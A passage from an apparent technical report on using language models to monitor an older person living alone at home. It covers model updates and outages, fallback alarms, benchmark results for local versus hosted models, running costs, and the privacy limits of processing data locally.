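Takeda and colleagues found that newer versions of a language model did worse at activity recognition, a result cited in *Thou Shalt Not Prompt*. GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-4 on the leaked sensor files, but it did better than the older gpt-3.5-turbo when Civitarese and colleagues used it in ADL-LLM. These few results, all from models that are now old, suggest that nobody can tell in advance how an update will affect a particular prompt, which its designers have adjusted to suit one model. They don't suggest that activity recognition generally gets worse with newer models, which are better at most things.

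Even an improvement to the model can cause problems for a service that compares this month with last month. In the earlier example, the system reports about 8 bathroom visits in a healthy week, when Ruth gets up once a night. Suppose a new version of the model detects every real visit but more often mistakes movement in the hall for a trip to the bathroom, adding one false visit a night. The weekly total rises to 14. The old model would report a total that high in only about one healthy week in forty, so Ruth's daughter may reasonably call a doctor, although nothing about Ruth has changed.

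Developers who buy model access through an API can usually request a dated version of a model instead of a name that always points to the latest one. This prevents planned changes for as long as the provider offers that version. Alexa+ customers can't do this because Amazon decides which model handles each request.

A monitoring company can also keep a set of recorded windows with known answers and test each new version on it before accepting that version. The set has to be large enough to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, a test of 20 windows should show about 16 correct instead of 18, but the old model would score 16 or lower by chance about 13% of the time. With 200 windows, chance alone would be very unlikely to cause a fall from 180 to 160. The company should also check the dangerous activities separately, because a new version could improve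 its average by getting better at telling lunch from dinner while starting to miss people leaving at night.

### Withdrawal and closure

A company that depends on one dated version of a model has to switch to another when the provider retires it. Providers usually announce retirements in advance, so a competent company has time to test a replacement.

Governments can also take a model off the market. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal-affairs site Lawfare in October 2026, describes such a case. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Those 19 days amount to 456 hours, which is more downtime than Ruth's chain would have in four years. A service built entirely on one of those models would have had to switch models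 or stop.

Ruth's service needed neither, and this was one of the easier failures to recover from because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models were still on sale. A household that has downloaded an open model is safer still, since the copy on its hub keeps working even if the developer stops distributing the model.

A maker's closure is worse, because the household loses the device as well as the model. Moxie was a talking robot for children that cost about $800 and relied on a hosted language model for conversation. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through and that the robots would soon stop working. Embodied later released software that let technically able owners run a replacement server at home, but they needed their own account with a model provider and so still depended on a hosted model.

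When a device's maker closes, it helps if the device accepts instructions from somebody else's software, which buyers can check for only before they buy. A second model provider or a mobile connection would not have helped Moxie's owners. Accepting other software matters more for a fall monitor than for a toy, because a replacement may have to learn the resident's routine from the beginning.

### Who gets hurt

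With a failure rate of 1.2%, a lamp ignores about one voice command in 84, which is no more than a nuisance.

A fall alarm can stop working without anyone noticing, but the outage does harm only if someone falls during it. The harm then depends on how long the person lies on the floor, which may be until the next visit. A family therefore needs to know how long a failure can last before somebody hears about it, and an annual uptime figure doesn't show that.

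Somebody who is paralysed from the neck down and runs the home by voice will notice an outage immediately but can't use the usual remedies, which require hands. During the Google Home failure in August 2026 the phone app still worked, but that is little use to a person who can't pick up a phone. Eight Sleep's customers could get out of a bed that was stuck at an angle, but a paralysed person could not do so without help. If the same voice assistant opens the front door and calls for help, its failure can also leave the person unable to call anyone or let them in. They need a second way to give commands that doesn't use the same cloud, such as speech recognition that runs on a phone kept within earshot, or a breath-operated switch.

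So far, no publicly documented injury or death in telecare, the remote monitoring of people who need care, has been tied to the failure of a hosted language model. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people have relied on such services for long and a missed alert leaves little evidence for an investigator to find. For example, after a fall, a relative may conclude that it happened too quickly for anyone to help.

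Telecare has suffered from changes to infrastructure that others control. During Britain's move from copper to digital telephone lines, some people tried to use their telecare alarms and found that they had failed. The government reported these serious incidents in December 2023, and telephone companies then signed a charter to protect telecare customers. The alarms depended on a network whose owner had its own reasons for changing it and did not always know which customers had alarms. A provider that updates or retires a language model knows even less about who depends on it.

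### Fallbacks

Eight Sleep had a fallback ready within two days of the AWS outage, though the release was gradual. According to the company's *Making the Pod outage-proof*, the phone app in this "Backup Mode" connects directly to the bed over Bluetooth, so the owner can turn the bed on or off, set the temperature, lay the base flat and silence an alarm. The bed stores its sensor data and sends it to the company later, so sleep reports arrive late but without gaps. The app shows when it is in Backup Mode, so owners know what they have lost.

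Users of the bed lose the automatic adjustments during the night, which rely on cloud analysis. More surprisingly, they also lose the bedtime schedule and can't save a new alarm. A schedule needs only a clock and a little memory, which would both fit in a bed. A company could keep many more functions working by designing a fallback from the beginning than by adding one to a finished product, which is relevant to whether the law should require offline functions.

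The bed switches to Backup Mode automatically after five minutes without Wi-Fi. If Eight Sleep's cloud fails, however, the company's staff have to notice and turn the mode on for the affected beds. That is tolerable for a mattress, but a hub that monitors someone at night should switch over automatically in both cases.

Ruth's hub could adapt TRACE's three-minute rule as its fallback. If the front door opens between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. and no room shows movement for the next three minutes, the hub calls her daughter. The rule works without a description of Ruth. But it can't distinguish Ruth leaving from a night nurse leaving, and it would also raise a false alarm if Ruth stood still, so it would produce more false alarms than a good model. Her daughter may start to ignore the calls after driving two hours for nothing, but without the fallback she would get no alarm at all during an outage.

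A designer might set the hub to apply this rule only when the hosted model fails to reply. The AWS outage shows the risk. Amazon's customer support site moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid answers, so the site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours. The hub would have the same weakness. If the model wrongly labels Ruth's walk "using the bathroom", the hub has still received a reply, so it won't apply the rule.

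It is safer to run the rule all the time and let the model add to it. The model can explain the alarm to the daughter, or raise others that the rule would miss, but it can't cancel the call. This design gives up one benefit of a language model, that it could have recognised the nurse. The company could recover some of that benefit by letting the nurse press a button on the way out.

### Alarms that report their own failure

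A hub that has failed can't report its own failure, so the usual solution is a heartbeat check. The hub sends a short signal at regular intervals, and a separate computer raises the alarm when the signals stop. If the hub reports every minute and the computer waits for five missed reports, the daughter learns of a failure within about six minutes. A shorter wait would wake her whenever the broadband restarts. The message should specify what has stopped ("the door alarm at your mother's flat has been offline since 2:05") so she can decide whether to call a neighbour or go back to sleep.

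The monitor that checks whether the alert service is working should run on a system that won't fail along with it. If the device maker runs both with the same cloud host, one fault can stop both, much as a single outage affected Ring's doorbells and its support line. The provider's own status page is a poor substitute for a separate monitor, as owners of Google Home speakers found on 30 June.

Automatic checks can also cause failures. Later in the AWS outage, a system that tests servers and removes unhealthy ones began testing new servers before their network connections were ready. It removed healthy servers, put them back when the next test succeeded and removed them again. Engineers restored the lost capacity by switching off the automatic removal. A home system can avoid the worst of these failures if a failed check triggers a warning or a fallback and never switches off a sensor that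 may still be working.

A heartbeat shows only that the hub is running and connected, so it would continue normally even if the model returned nonsense. To catch that, the hub can test the model every hour with a made-up window of sensor data in which the front door opens at 3 a.m. and the flat goes quiet. If the answer isn't "leaving home", something is wrong, whether the cause is a faulty processor, an overly strict filter or a new version of the model. Ruth's service already makes 720 requests a day, so 24 more would increase the bill by about 3%. The hub must mark these tests so that correct answers don't trigger calls to her daughter.

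The last part of the chain is a person, who may miss an alert even when the heartbeat works. The daughter's phone might be on silent, so the system should ask her to confirm that she has seen the alert and call someone else if she doesn't.

### Local hubs fail too

Supporters of hosting can fairly reply that a computer in somebody's flat also breaks, and nobody is on duty to repair it. Amazon had engineers working on the October fault within the hour, in the middle of the night. If Ruth's hub fails at midnight, her daughter may not discover it until the weekend, and may then have to order a new one and drive two hours to install it.

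Repair time can matter more than how often something fails. If the hub breaks once every three years and takes five days to replace, it is down for an average of 40 hours a year. That is about as long as a model provider that works 99.5% of the time, and far more than the 8.8 hours assumed for the hub in the table. Ruth might also unplug it, as the 84-year-old in Lee and colleagues' study removed her sensors.

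But the hosted service needs a hub as well. If the hub is down for 40 hours a year instead of 8.8, every row in the table gets about 31 hours worse, including the rows for hosted models. The reply counts against local processing in particular only to the extent that a computer able to run a language model breaks more often than a simple hub or takes longer to replace. Both are probably true, since such a computer has more parts, produces more heat and costs more. Keeping the door rule on the simple hub and running the model on a separate machine would limit the damage, because the alarm would still work if the model failed.

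A broken hub leaves one family without alerts, while a broken cloud service leaves all its customers without them at the same time. The cloud failure is easier to notice, because thousands of people complain, but harder to make up for. A monitoring company can telephone one resident whose hub has stopped reporting, but not ten thousand residents in the same hour.

A household can get most of the advantage of having staff without sending out sensor data. A monitoring company could watch the heartbeat signals from many local hubs and keep a preconfigured spare in a cupboard at each flat. If a neighbour can plug it in within two hours of a call, a failure every three years means an average of 40 minutes of downtime a year. The company would learn whether the hub was running, but nothing about where Ruth was.

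## How well models running in the home perform

A model in the home may have two quite different jobs, activity recognition and planning device actions. Planning means turning a request such as "dim the balcony light" into commands that the devices accept. It suits a language model better because the resident puts the request into words and the home's software lists every device that could satisfy it. For activity recognition, the model has to infer what the resident is doing from sensor readings, which often fit several activities equally well.

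Local models now come close to hosted ones at controlling devices. They are much weaker at recognising activities, but hosted models have trouble with that too, and a classifier trained on the home's own data often does at least as well as either.

### Controlling devices

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested seven open-weight models, which anybody can download, and two hosted models from Anthropic. The 280 tasks came from Wactorz, an open-source home-automation program, and used the device lists of two real Home Assistant installations, one in a household and one in an office. Gemma models come from Google and Qwen models from Alibaba, and the number in a model's name is usually its parameter count in billions. These are some of the scores, in per cent.

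| Model | Controlling devices | Planning automations | Writing code | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B (local) | 50.9 | 52.0 | 38.0 | 58.2 |
| Gemma4 E4B (local) | 81.9 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 78.6 |
| Gemma4 12B (local) | 95.7 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 88.2 |
| Gemma4 26B (local) | 94.8 | 88.0 | 80.0 | 90.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 93.1 | 82.0 | 94.0 | 89.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) | 99.1 | 84.0 | 100.0 | 95.4 |

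Gemma4 26B is too big to count as a small language model, but its parameters need only about 13 gigabytes of memory when compressed to four bits each. It did slightly better overall than Haiku, but Sonnet 5 was probably better than Gemma at controlling devices. In five of the 116 cases, only one of Gemma and Sonnet 5 was right, and each time it was Sonnet 5. If the two were equally good, all five would favor the same model about one time in 16 (2 × 0.5⁵), so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. The gap in writing code is much clearer, and it matters when a household wants an automation that needs a new program, such as one that averages a sensor's readings over time. Anthropic sells stronger models than Haiku and Sonnet 5, so the comparison doesn't show how far local models are from the best hosted ones.

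The researchers then ran Wactorz live in one installation, and a person judged whether each request had its intended effect and no others. When every model call was hosted, 40 of 46 requests succeeded, compared with 36 when every call was local. Most of the difference came from the 20 requests for automations, where the hosted version succeeded on 15 and the local version on 12. On the other 26, which were simple commands and requests it should refuse, the hosted version got 25 right and the local version 24. Asked to turn on the living room lights when the living room door opened, the hosted version immediately switched on every light in the house. The local versions correctly replied that the door had no sensor.

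The smallest models failed in ways that an average score doesn't show. When Kasnesis and colleagues asked for devices that the home didn't have, Gemma4 E2B operated something anyway in 87% of cases. Qwen3.5 0.8B refused all of these requests, but it also refused every other request. Restricting models to devices in the home would not have prevented most of the unwanted actions, because 53 of the 70 commands that models issued in response to impossible requests named the wrong device but one that did exist.

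*Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) reports that an older Qwen model with seven billion parameters responded to "good night, secure the front door" with a command to unlock the door followed by a command to lock it. Two smaller versions produced only a lock command, but in a form the system did not accept.

Trail is designed to prevent such errors. It uses a four-billion-parameter model that selects from lists instead of generating text. The model picks a room, then a device in that room, then an operation on that device, and gives each choice a probability. Trail multiplies the three probabilities and refuses the command if the product is below a set threshold. Suppose someone with a light in the living room and another on the balcony says "turn off the light". The model might give the living room a probability of 0.50, the light 0.95 and switching it off 0.98, so the product is about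 0.47. With a threshold of 0.6, Trail would refuse the command.

Trail correctly handled 85.3% of requests designed to test how it copes with changes to the home, compared with 69.8% for a model of the same size that the researchers had trained to write commands. It still can't reliably judge how large a change to make, and raised the heating from 21°C to 26°C when asked to make the room "a bit warmer". The scores come from generated datasets, so they are weak evidence of how Trail would handle the mumbled and half-finished requests of real residents.

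Yin and colleagues had already shown that careful design could compensate for a weaker model. In their virtual home, Llama3-8B scored 0.63 with the prompts of an earlier assistant, Sasha, and 0.92 with Harmony's. Sasha with GPT-4 scored 0.90. This score measures only whether the home could carry out the assistant's plan, not whether people would like the result. Eighteen people also rated the assistants' actions on a five-point scale, giving Harmony 3.91 and Sasha with GPT-4 3.21. They did not test GPT-4 with Harmony's prompts, so this comparison is between two assistants rather than two models. Yin and colleagues also had five people try Harmony in a room set up as a home, but they report no response times.

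*AdaHome* (2026) compared home assistants in a simulated home with 12 devices and found that complex reasoning procedures suit small models poorly, partly because the model has to decide after each step whether to continue. Hosted models also handle harder requests better, as HomeLLaMA's designers concede. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), Google's hosted Gemini-3.1-Pro completed 85.2% of smart-home tasks, while the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far too large for an ordinary home computer, completed 75.5%. The gap was wider on tasks that needed complex reasoning.

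### Recognising activities by comparing sentences

Dhekane and Ploetz's method, which replaces the prompt with a comparison of embeddings, is the cheapest way to use language in recognising activities. For Ruth's two minutes, the template in *Thou Shalt Not Prompt* would produce a summary something like this:

> The activity started at 2:11 AM and ended at 2:13 AM, at night. It lasted two minutes. It took place mainly in the hall and partly in the bedroom. The sensors that fired most were the motion sensor in the bedroom and the motion sensor in the hall.

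The summary leaves out the front door because its sensor fired once while each motion sensor fired twice, and the template has room for only two sensors. The designers can correct this with a special rule. For the MARBLE dataset, Dhekane and Ploetz always mention the phone's sensors if they fire, since the summary of a phone call would otherwise be unlikely to include the phone. Ruth's installer would need a similar rule for the front door.

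The sentence that describes each activity gives its usual length, its location and any sensor that identifies it. For leaving home, this might be "Leaving home takes place for seconds or minutes when a person walks through the hall and opens the front door". Once the encoder has produced the embeddings, the system compares two of them, *a* and *b*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

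The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles, with no similarity by this measure.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, none with an obvious meaning. For illustration, suppose they have three, which stand for night-time, movement in the hall and the front door. Ruth's summary is (2, 2, 3) if it mentions the door and (2, 2, 0) if it doesn't. The description of leaving home is (0, 2, 3), using the bathroom is (2, 3, 0) and sleeping is (3, 0, 0). With the door included, the similarity to leaving home is:

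(2×0 + 2×2 + 3×3) / (√17 × √13) = 13 / 14.87 ≈ 0.87

| Activity | Summary with the door | Summary without the door |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving home | **0.87** | 0.39 |
| Using the bathroom | 0.67 | **0.98** |
| Sleeping | 0.49 | 0.71 |

The system chooses the highest value in each column, so one rule about the front door determines whether the hub calls Ruth's daughter or records a trip to the bathroom. The wrong answer has the higher similarity.

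Dhekane and Ploetz tested the method on six public datasets. Accuracy is the share of labels that were right.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Accuracy without summaries | Accuracy without descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARBLE | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Aruba | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| ARAS | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Milan | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Kyoto7 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
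| Cairo | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

On MARBLE the method's weighted F1 was 0.77, slightly below the 0.80 that ADL-LLM achieved by prompting a hosted model. The method depends heavily on the sentences, since the last two columns show that accuracy on Aruba fell from 0.71 to 0.09 without the summaries and to 0.02 without the descriptions. An encoder built to detect paraphrases also reduced accuracy, from 0.63 to 0.33 on Milan. Replacing cosine similarity with straight-line distance made no difference, as expected if every embedding has the same length.

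The method mostly confused activities with similar meanings. Two people lived in the Cairo home, and the labels distinguish one resident's sleep from the other's, which a summary of rooms and sensors can't do. In Kyoto7, the method confused going from bed to the toilet with personal hygiene. Ruth lives alone, so the first error would not affect her, but the second might if her nurse wanted to count her visits to the toilet.

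Live monitoring also makes it hard to supply the activity's duration, which is part of the summary and helps to separate a night's sleep from a walk to the bathroom. Ruth's windows all last two minutes, so her summaries would all give the same duration. A hub would have to find the beginning and end of each activity to supply its actual duration, but an alarm can't wait for the activity to end.

Labelled examples help somewhat. Using up to five per activity raised weighted F1 by about 13.5% overall on the five datasets other than Milan. The result depended heavily on which examples the researchers happened to draw, and on some datasets adding more examples lowered the score.

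### A team of small models

In November 2026, Shirali and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium took the opposite approach, making about five calls to small models for each window of sensor data. One of their two specialist models distinguishes relaxing from housekeeping, and the other distinguishes cooking from washing up. Both specialists and the model that makes the final decision are copies of an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

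Dividing the work among specialists helped more than adding general-purpose models or using a larger final model. With the specialists, the system reached a macro F1 of 0.643 over a day and a half of the Aruba data, compared with 0.568 when the final model received the specialists' instructions in its own prompt. A final model four times the size raised the score only from 0.643 to 0.659. Adding three general-purpose models, each making its own prediction for every window, lowered the score of a similar system from 0.598 to 0.543.

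Over a full week, macro F1 was 0.567 and accuracy was 0.66. The system recognised work (F1 0.87) and sleep (0.84) well, but scored only 0.15 for washing dishes and 0.12 for going from bed to the toilet. It found 37% of the readings from these toilet trips, which, with an F1 of 0.12, means that only about 7% of the readings it labelled as toilet trips came from one. The earlier calculation that revealed Ruth's infection relied on catching four visits in five, so it would not work with this system.

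The system also could not have reported that Ruth had gone out. Shirali and colleagues left entering and leaving home off the list of activities because both are too short for windows of 25 readings.

Trained classifiers remain more accurate on Aruba. Shirali and colleagues cite one from 2017 with an accuracy of 0.88, but it used different preprocessing and a different period, so the gap is only approximate. Their own one-week test is also slightly generous because it includes data they had used to design the system, and it covers only one home and one run. They ran every model through OpenRouter and measured neither speed nor energy use, so the study is evidence about how well small models label activities, but not about whether a home computer could make five such calls in sequence.

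### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier doesn't always outperform a zero-shot language model. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* compared DeXAR, a classifier trained on 70% of each dataset, with zero-shot GPT-4o. DeXAR had a higher weighted F1 on MARBLE (0.86 against 0.80), but GPT-4o was slightly better in both real homes (0.97 against 0.96 in Home A, and 0.75 against 0.72 in Home B). In Home A, DeXAR never recognised snacking, which was rare in its training data, while GPT-4o scored 0.40.

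These homes had sensors on cupboards, beds and chairs, from which a language model can infer activities using common sense. It can infer much less from motion sensors. In one window of data from the Milan home, the resident was working, but GPT-4o answered "kitchen activity". It was given readings of movement near the desk, the piano, the armchair, the fridge and the stove, and it gave the kitchen sensors the most weight. A classifier trained in that home can learn which pattern of movement accompanies work there. For a household with mostly motion sensors, paying for a hosted model may therefore achieve less than adding a few sensors or recording activities for a week.

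A classifier can also recognize activities while a language model only writes the report. *Collaborative Lightweight LLM Agents for Daily Activity Summarization on Edge Devices* describes such a system, which Inohara, Amano and colleagues built at the University of Osaka for older people who live alone. The classifier is a random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees, and the language model is Gemma2 2B. Both are meant to run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. The data came from motion sensors and power meters in two older people's homes, recorded for six days in each.

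The abstract reports "95.8% accuracy in activity recognition", but that figure is the share of activities that the written summary placed at the right time when the language model was given the true list of activities. The random forest itself labelled 76% of quarter-hour slots correctly, or 92% with half an hour's tolerance. When the language models were given the forest's imperfect list, 87% of the activities in Gemma's summaries had the right time, compared with 81% for GPT-4o. So a tiny model can write the daily report about as well as a hosted one, at least after training on examples from a larger model.

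The recognition result is less reliable than it looks because the test contained only 96 slots, which add up to a single day. The forest recognised going out perfectly, but this occurred in only two slots, and it missed all six slots in which somebody used the toilet. *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 132 papers and describes most datasets in the field as small, curated and specific to one context, with different sensors and definitions of activities. Good results in one home are therefore weak evidence of how well a model will perform in another.

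If a resident will wear a watch, activity recognition can be fast and run in the home. *STELLA* (Sivaroopan, Zomaya and Thilakarathna, 2026) trains a compact program to compress several seconds of movement readings into 16 units that a language model can process directly, without converting the readings to text. The language model is the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. It scores how well each activity label fits and generates no text. Across seven public datasets, F1 ranged from about 70% to 97%. For one person whose activities the system had recognised poorly, training on some of that person's labelled data raised F1 from 71% to 93%.

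Nobody has run STELLA in a home or on data from door and motion sensors, and somebody would have to train a new front end for Ruth's flat. Ruth would also have to keep the watch on, which is a lot to ask of a person with dementia.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A monitoring service has to recognise danger as well as ordinary activities, and hosted models have a clearer advantage in recognising danger. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,400 descriptions of homes, half normal and half with a fault or hazard, such as a heater and an air conditioner running together. Some are snapshots of 62 devices, and others are sequences of events with an average length of about 400. All figures in this table are percentages, and a false alarm is a normal case that the model called abnormal.

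| Model | Snapshots: F1 | Snapshots: false alarms | Sequences: F1 | Sequences: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (hosted) | 79.3 | 29.7 | 66.8 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5 (hosted) | 79.0 | 5.5 | 57.1 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (hosted) | 73.5 | 47.2 | 67.6 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3 32B (open-weight) | 64.8 | 73.3 | 62.3 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 8B (open-weight) | 46.2 | 37.5 | 57.2 | 54.0 |

The F1 scores for sequences are worse than they appear. A program that labelled every case abnormal would catch all the problems, and half its alarms would be right, giving an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. Only the two Gemini models score higher, but only slightly.

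If Ruth's hub checked a snapshot of the flat's sensor data once an hour, GPT-5's error rate would produce about 1.3 false alarms a day and Qwen3 8B's about nine. Her daughter might tolerate one or two a day for a while, but she would switch off a system that raised nine. Qwen3 8B was also poor at identifying the devices responsible. It scored 0.05 on snapshots, against 0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where 1 means that a model named exactly the right devices.

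All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Zou and colleagues also inserted the problems themselves, and GPT-5 generated some of the normal cases, which may not resemble the cluttered data from a real house. Even so, the results are a good reason not to rely solely on a small general-purpose model for an alarm. A long list of irrelevant devices doesn't affect a rule about an open front door at night, because the rule doesn't use their data.

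### Hardware, speed and cost

A local model must also answer in time. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) timed a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical exam questions, with and without written reasoning before the answer. The model ran on a data-centre processor, so many home computers would be slower.

| System | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sivaroopan and colleagues | Samsung S23 Ultra phone, graphics chip | 0.04 seconds per label |
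| Sivaroopan and colleagues | The same phone, main processor | 0.38 seconds per label |
| Inohara and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 4 | 1.5 minutes for a three-hour summary, 6.5 minutes for a daily one |
| Alkiek and colleagues, direct answer | Nvidia A40 data-centre processor | 9.8 seconds per question |
| Alkiek and colleagues, with reasoning | The same processor | 81 seconds per question |

The Raspberry Pi is fast enough for a report that the family reads the next day, but not for Ruth's alarm. It writes 0.6 to 0.7 tokens a second, and a token is about three-quarters of a word. In two minutes it could write about 60 words, and it would also have to read the prompt before the next window arrived. Comparing embeddings would be much more practical on a cheap hub. Dhekane and Ploetz's encoder has about 82 million parameters, fewer than the GPT-2 model that the phone runs a dozen times for each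 of STELLA's labels.

Kasnesis and colleagues ran all their local models on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. Most home computers have far less, but the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that did best at controlling devices would fit on a much smaller machine.

Hosted models require no such purchase, but sending them a constant stream of sensor data can be very expensive. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* puts the price of GPT-4o at about $230 per home per day. The arithmetic is right, since a 16-second window with 80% overlap starts every 3.2 seconds, which makes 27,000 windows a day at $0.0085 each. Most of the bill comes from the overlap and the short windows, as the next table shows. For the local machines, the table assumes a working life of five years, electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and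 round figures for price and average power.

| Set-up | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a new window every 3.2 seconds | $230 |
| GPT-4o, Ruth's 720 two-minute windows | $6.12 |
| GPT-4o, 115 windows of 25 readings, as on Aruba | $0.98 |
| Home computer for $4,000, 100 watts | $2.67 |
| Home computer for $1,000, 30 watts | $0.69 |
| Raspberry Pi for $100, 5 watts | $0.08 |

At Ruth's rate, GPT-4o would cost about $2,200 a year, so the family would recover the price of the $4,000 computer in roughly two years. That time depends on the hosted model. Alkiek and colleagues report that frontier models cost $50 per million output tokens in September 2026, so 720 replies of 200 tokens would cost $7.20 a day, not counting the prompts. A small hosted model would cost far less, and labelling bedtimes hardly requires a frontier model. The service could also save money by skipping windows in which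 no sensor has changed, which would be most of the night in a flat with one sleeping resident.

Voice control involves fewer calls but long prompts. In Kasnesis and colleagues' benchmark, each request to control a device included the full list of the home's devices, about 28,000 tokens on average. With Sonnet 5, a request to switch on a light came to roughly 8.5 cents, so 20 such commands a day would cost a household about $620 a year. The easiest way to save money would be to send a shorter list, which would also tell the provider less about the home.

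In the live test, Kasnesis and colleagues sent only the hardest work, planning and code-writing, to Sonnet 5 and kept the rest local. The system handled 39 of 46 requests for $0.70, compared with 40 requests for $2.47 when everything was hosted.

### What a local model can do when it is unsure

Systems usually send hard questions to a hosted model, which gives up the privacy the household was trying to protect. HARISSA offers two alternatives that keep the data local, either letting the model reason for longer or leaving the decision to a person.

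Alkiek and colleagues make that choice using the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They train the model so that these numbers indicate whether it is about to answer correctly. A simple formula converts them into a probability that the answer is correct, once before the model starts writing and once after it finishes. If a quick answer seems likely to be wrong, the model discards it and reasons step by step. If the new answer also looks doubtful, the system withholds it and asks a person.

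On the medical questions, quick answers were right 78.8% of the time, and reasoning on every question raised this to 86.2%. HARISSA reached 85.7% while reasoning on only 29% of the questions, which cut the average time from 81 seconds to 33. When it could refer questions to a person, it referred 8.7% of them and avoided 32% of its wrong answers. Out of 1,000 questions, it would refer 87, of which it would otherwise have answered about 46 wrongly and 41 correctly. It would still answer about 97 questions wrongly, compared with about 143 without referrals.

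At the same rate, a system in Ruth's flat would ask her daughter about 63 questions a day (8.7% of 720 windows), which is far too many. Ruth herself may not be able to say at 2 a.m. why she is in the hall. A monitoring service would have to ask only when the answer changes what somebody should do. It wouldn't need to ask whether Ruth is eating a meal or a snack.

HARISSA also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, which is unsuitable for an alarm. Suppose that missing Ruth's departure is 50 times as bad as waking her daughter for nothing. If *p* is the probability that Ruth has left, the hub should call whenever 50 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/51 (about 2%). Above that threshold, the hub should call even if "using the bathroom" is by far the most likely label.

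Such a low threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate. Ruth's service processes 210 windows between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., and a model that gave each quiet window a 3% chance of "leaving home" would raise alerts all night. HARISSA learns its probabilities from questions with known answers, and nobody has tested it on household data. To set the threshold safely, the monitoring company would need recordings of many ordinary nights in Ruth's flat. Because Ruth rarely goes out at night, it would also need recordings of a few evenings on which her daughter walks from the bed to the front door and leaves it open.

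## How much privacy each technical option delivers

A household that wants a language model's help without exposing its data can run the model at home, remove or disguise the sensitive parts of the data before sending it, use servers that prevent their own operator from seeing the data, or send the data in a form that a server can process but not read. These measures protect against different people. Running the model in Ruth's flat keeps her paragraph from OpenAI, but it doesn't protect her from a thief who takes the hub, a neighbour with a radio receiver or a relative who reads too much.

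### Local processing

A household that uses a local model no longer has to trust a model provider, but it must still trust the software that runs the model, the other programs on the same computer and everyone who can log in.

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) tested how well llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio, three popular programs for running models on a personal computer, protect prompts. The tests used four open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers put a random code in each prompt, let the model answer and then searched the computer for the code.

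After the model answered one prompt, the computer's memory still held 13 or 14 readable copies of that prompt. The software copies the text several times while preparing it for the model, then releases the memory without overwriting it. After twelve users had taken turns on one server, researchers could still read text from eleven of them. Modifying the software to wipe some of the copies removed 69% of the recoverable text, but the same eleven users remained exposed because one surviving copy is enough. Moving part of the work to a graphics card did not help. The text disappeared from the memory the researchers examined only when they shut the program down.

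An attacker can read this memory only with a program running on the same computer under the same user account. A hub that runs only the monitoring software offers few ways to get such a program running, far fewer than a family computer with browser extensions and games.

The disk is a bigger worry for Ruth. By default, LM Studio wrote prompts to an ordinary text log, where the researchers could still read them days later. Turning off one setting stopped this. Ollama left no prompts that they could find on disk and attempted no outside connections in 205 monitored sessions, so the text stayed on the computer. But if Ruth's hub kept a log like LM Studio's for a month, it would hold the same 21,600 descriptions as a provider's abuse log, on a device small enough for a visitor to steal. Disk encryption and a short retention period would remove most of this risk.

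Ibrahim and colleagues also found a serious flaw in how llama.cpp separates users. When the owner had enabled a feature that saves conversations, a user with a valid key could load another user's saved conversation. This worked in all 200 trials, and in 126 of them the model then repeated a secret that the other user had typed. The server also answered faster when it had already processed the same opening text. One model began its reply after 0.3 seconds instead of 3.0, so a user could tell from the delay whether somebody else had sent a particular text. Ruth shares her hub with nobody, but these flaws could matter in a sheltered-housing block where forty flats share one server, a setup that might also be described as local.

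Some local servers are open to anyone on the internet. On 4 July 2026, researchers counted 32,723 such servers running Ollama. They did not send the servers any prompts, and the count doesn't separate homes from offices and laboratories. Still, many owners have exposed their servers by mistake, which a professional operator would be less likely to do.

### Who controls the hub

Local processing moves control of the data from a company to whoever has the administrator's password, which in Ruth's case is her daughter. A typical hosted service might show the daughter only alerts and a daily summary, but with her own hub she could open the full history and see when Ruth slept, how often Ruth used the bathroom and how long the neighbour stayed.

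Ruth might mind her daughter seeing the log more than she would mind OpenAI having a copy. An OpenAI employee doesn't know her and has no reason to look her up, whereas her daughter may ask why she was up at four or decide from the log that she can no longer live alone. The risk is worse for someone whose partner installed the system to watch them, and a local model does not protect them from that partner.

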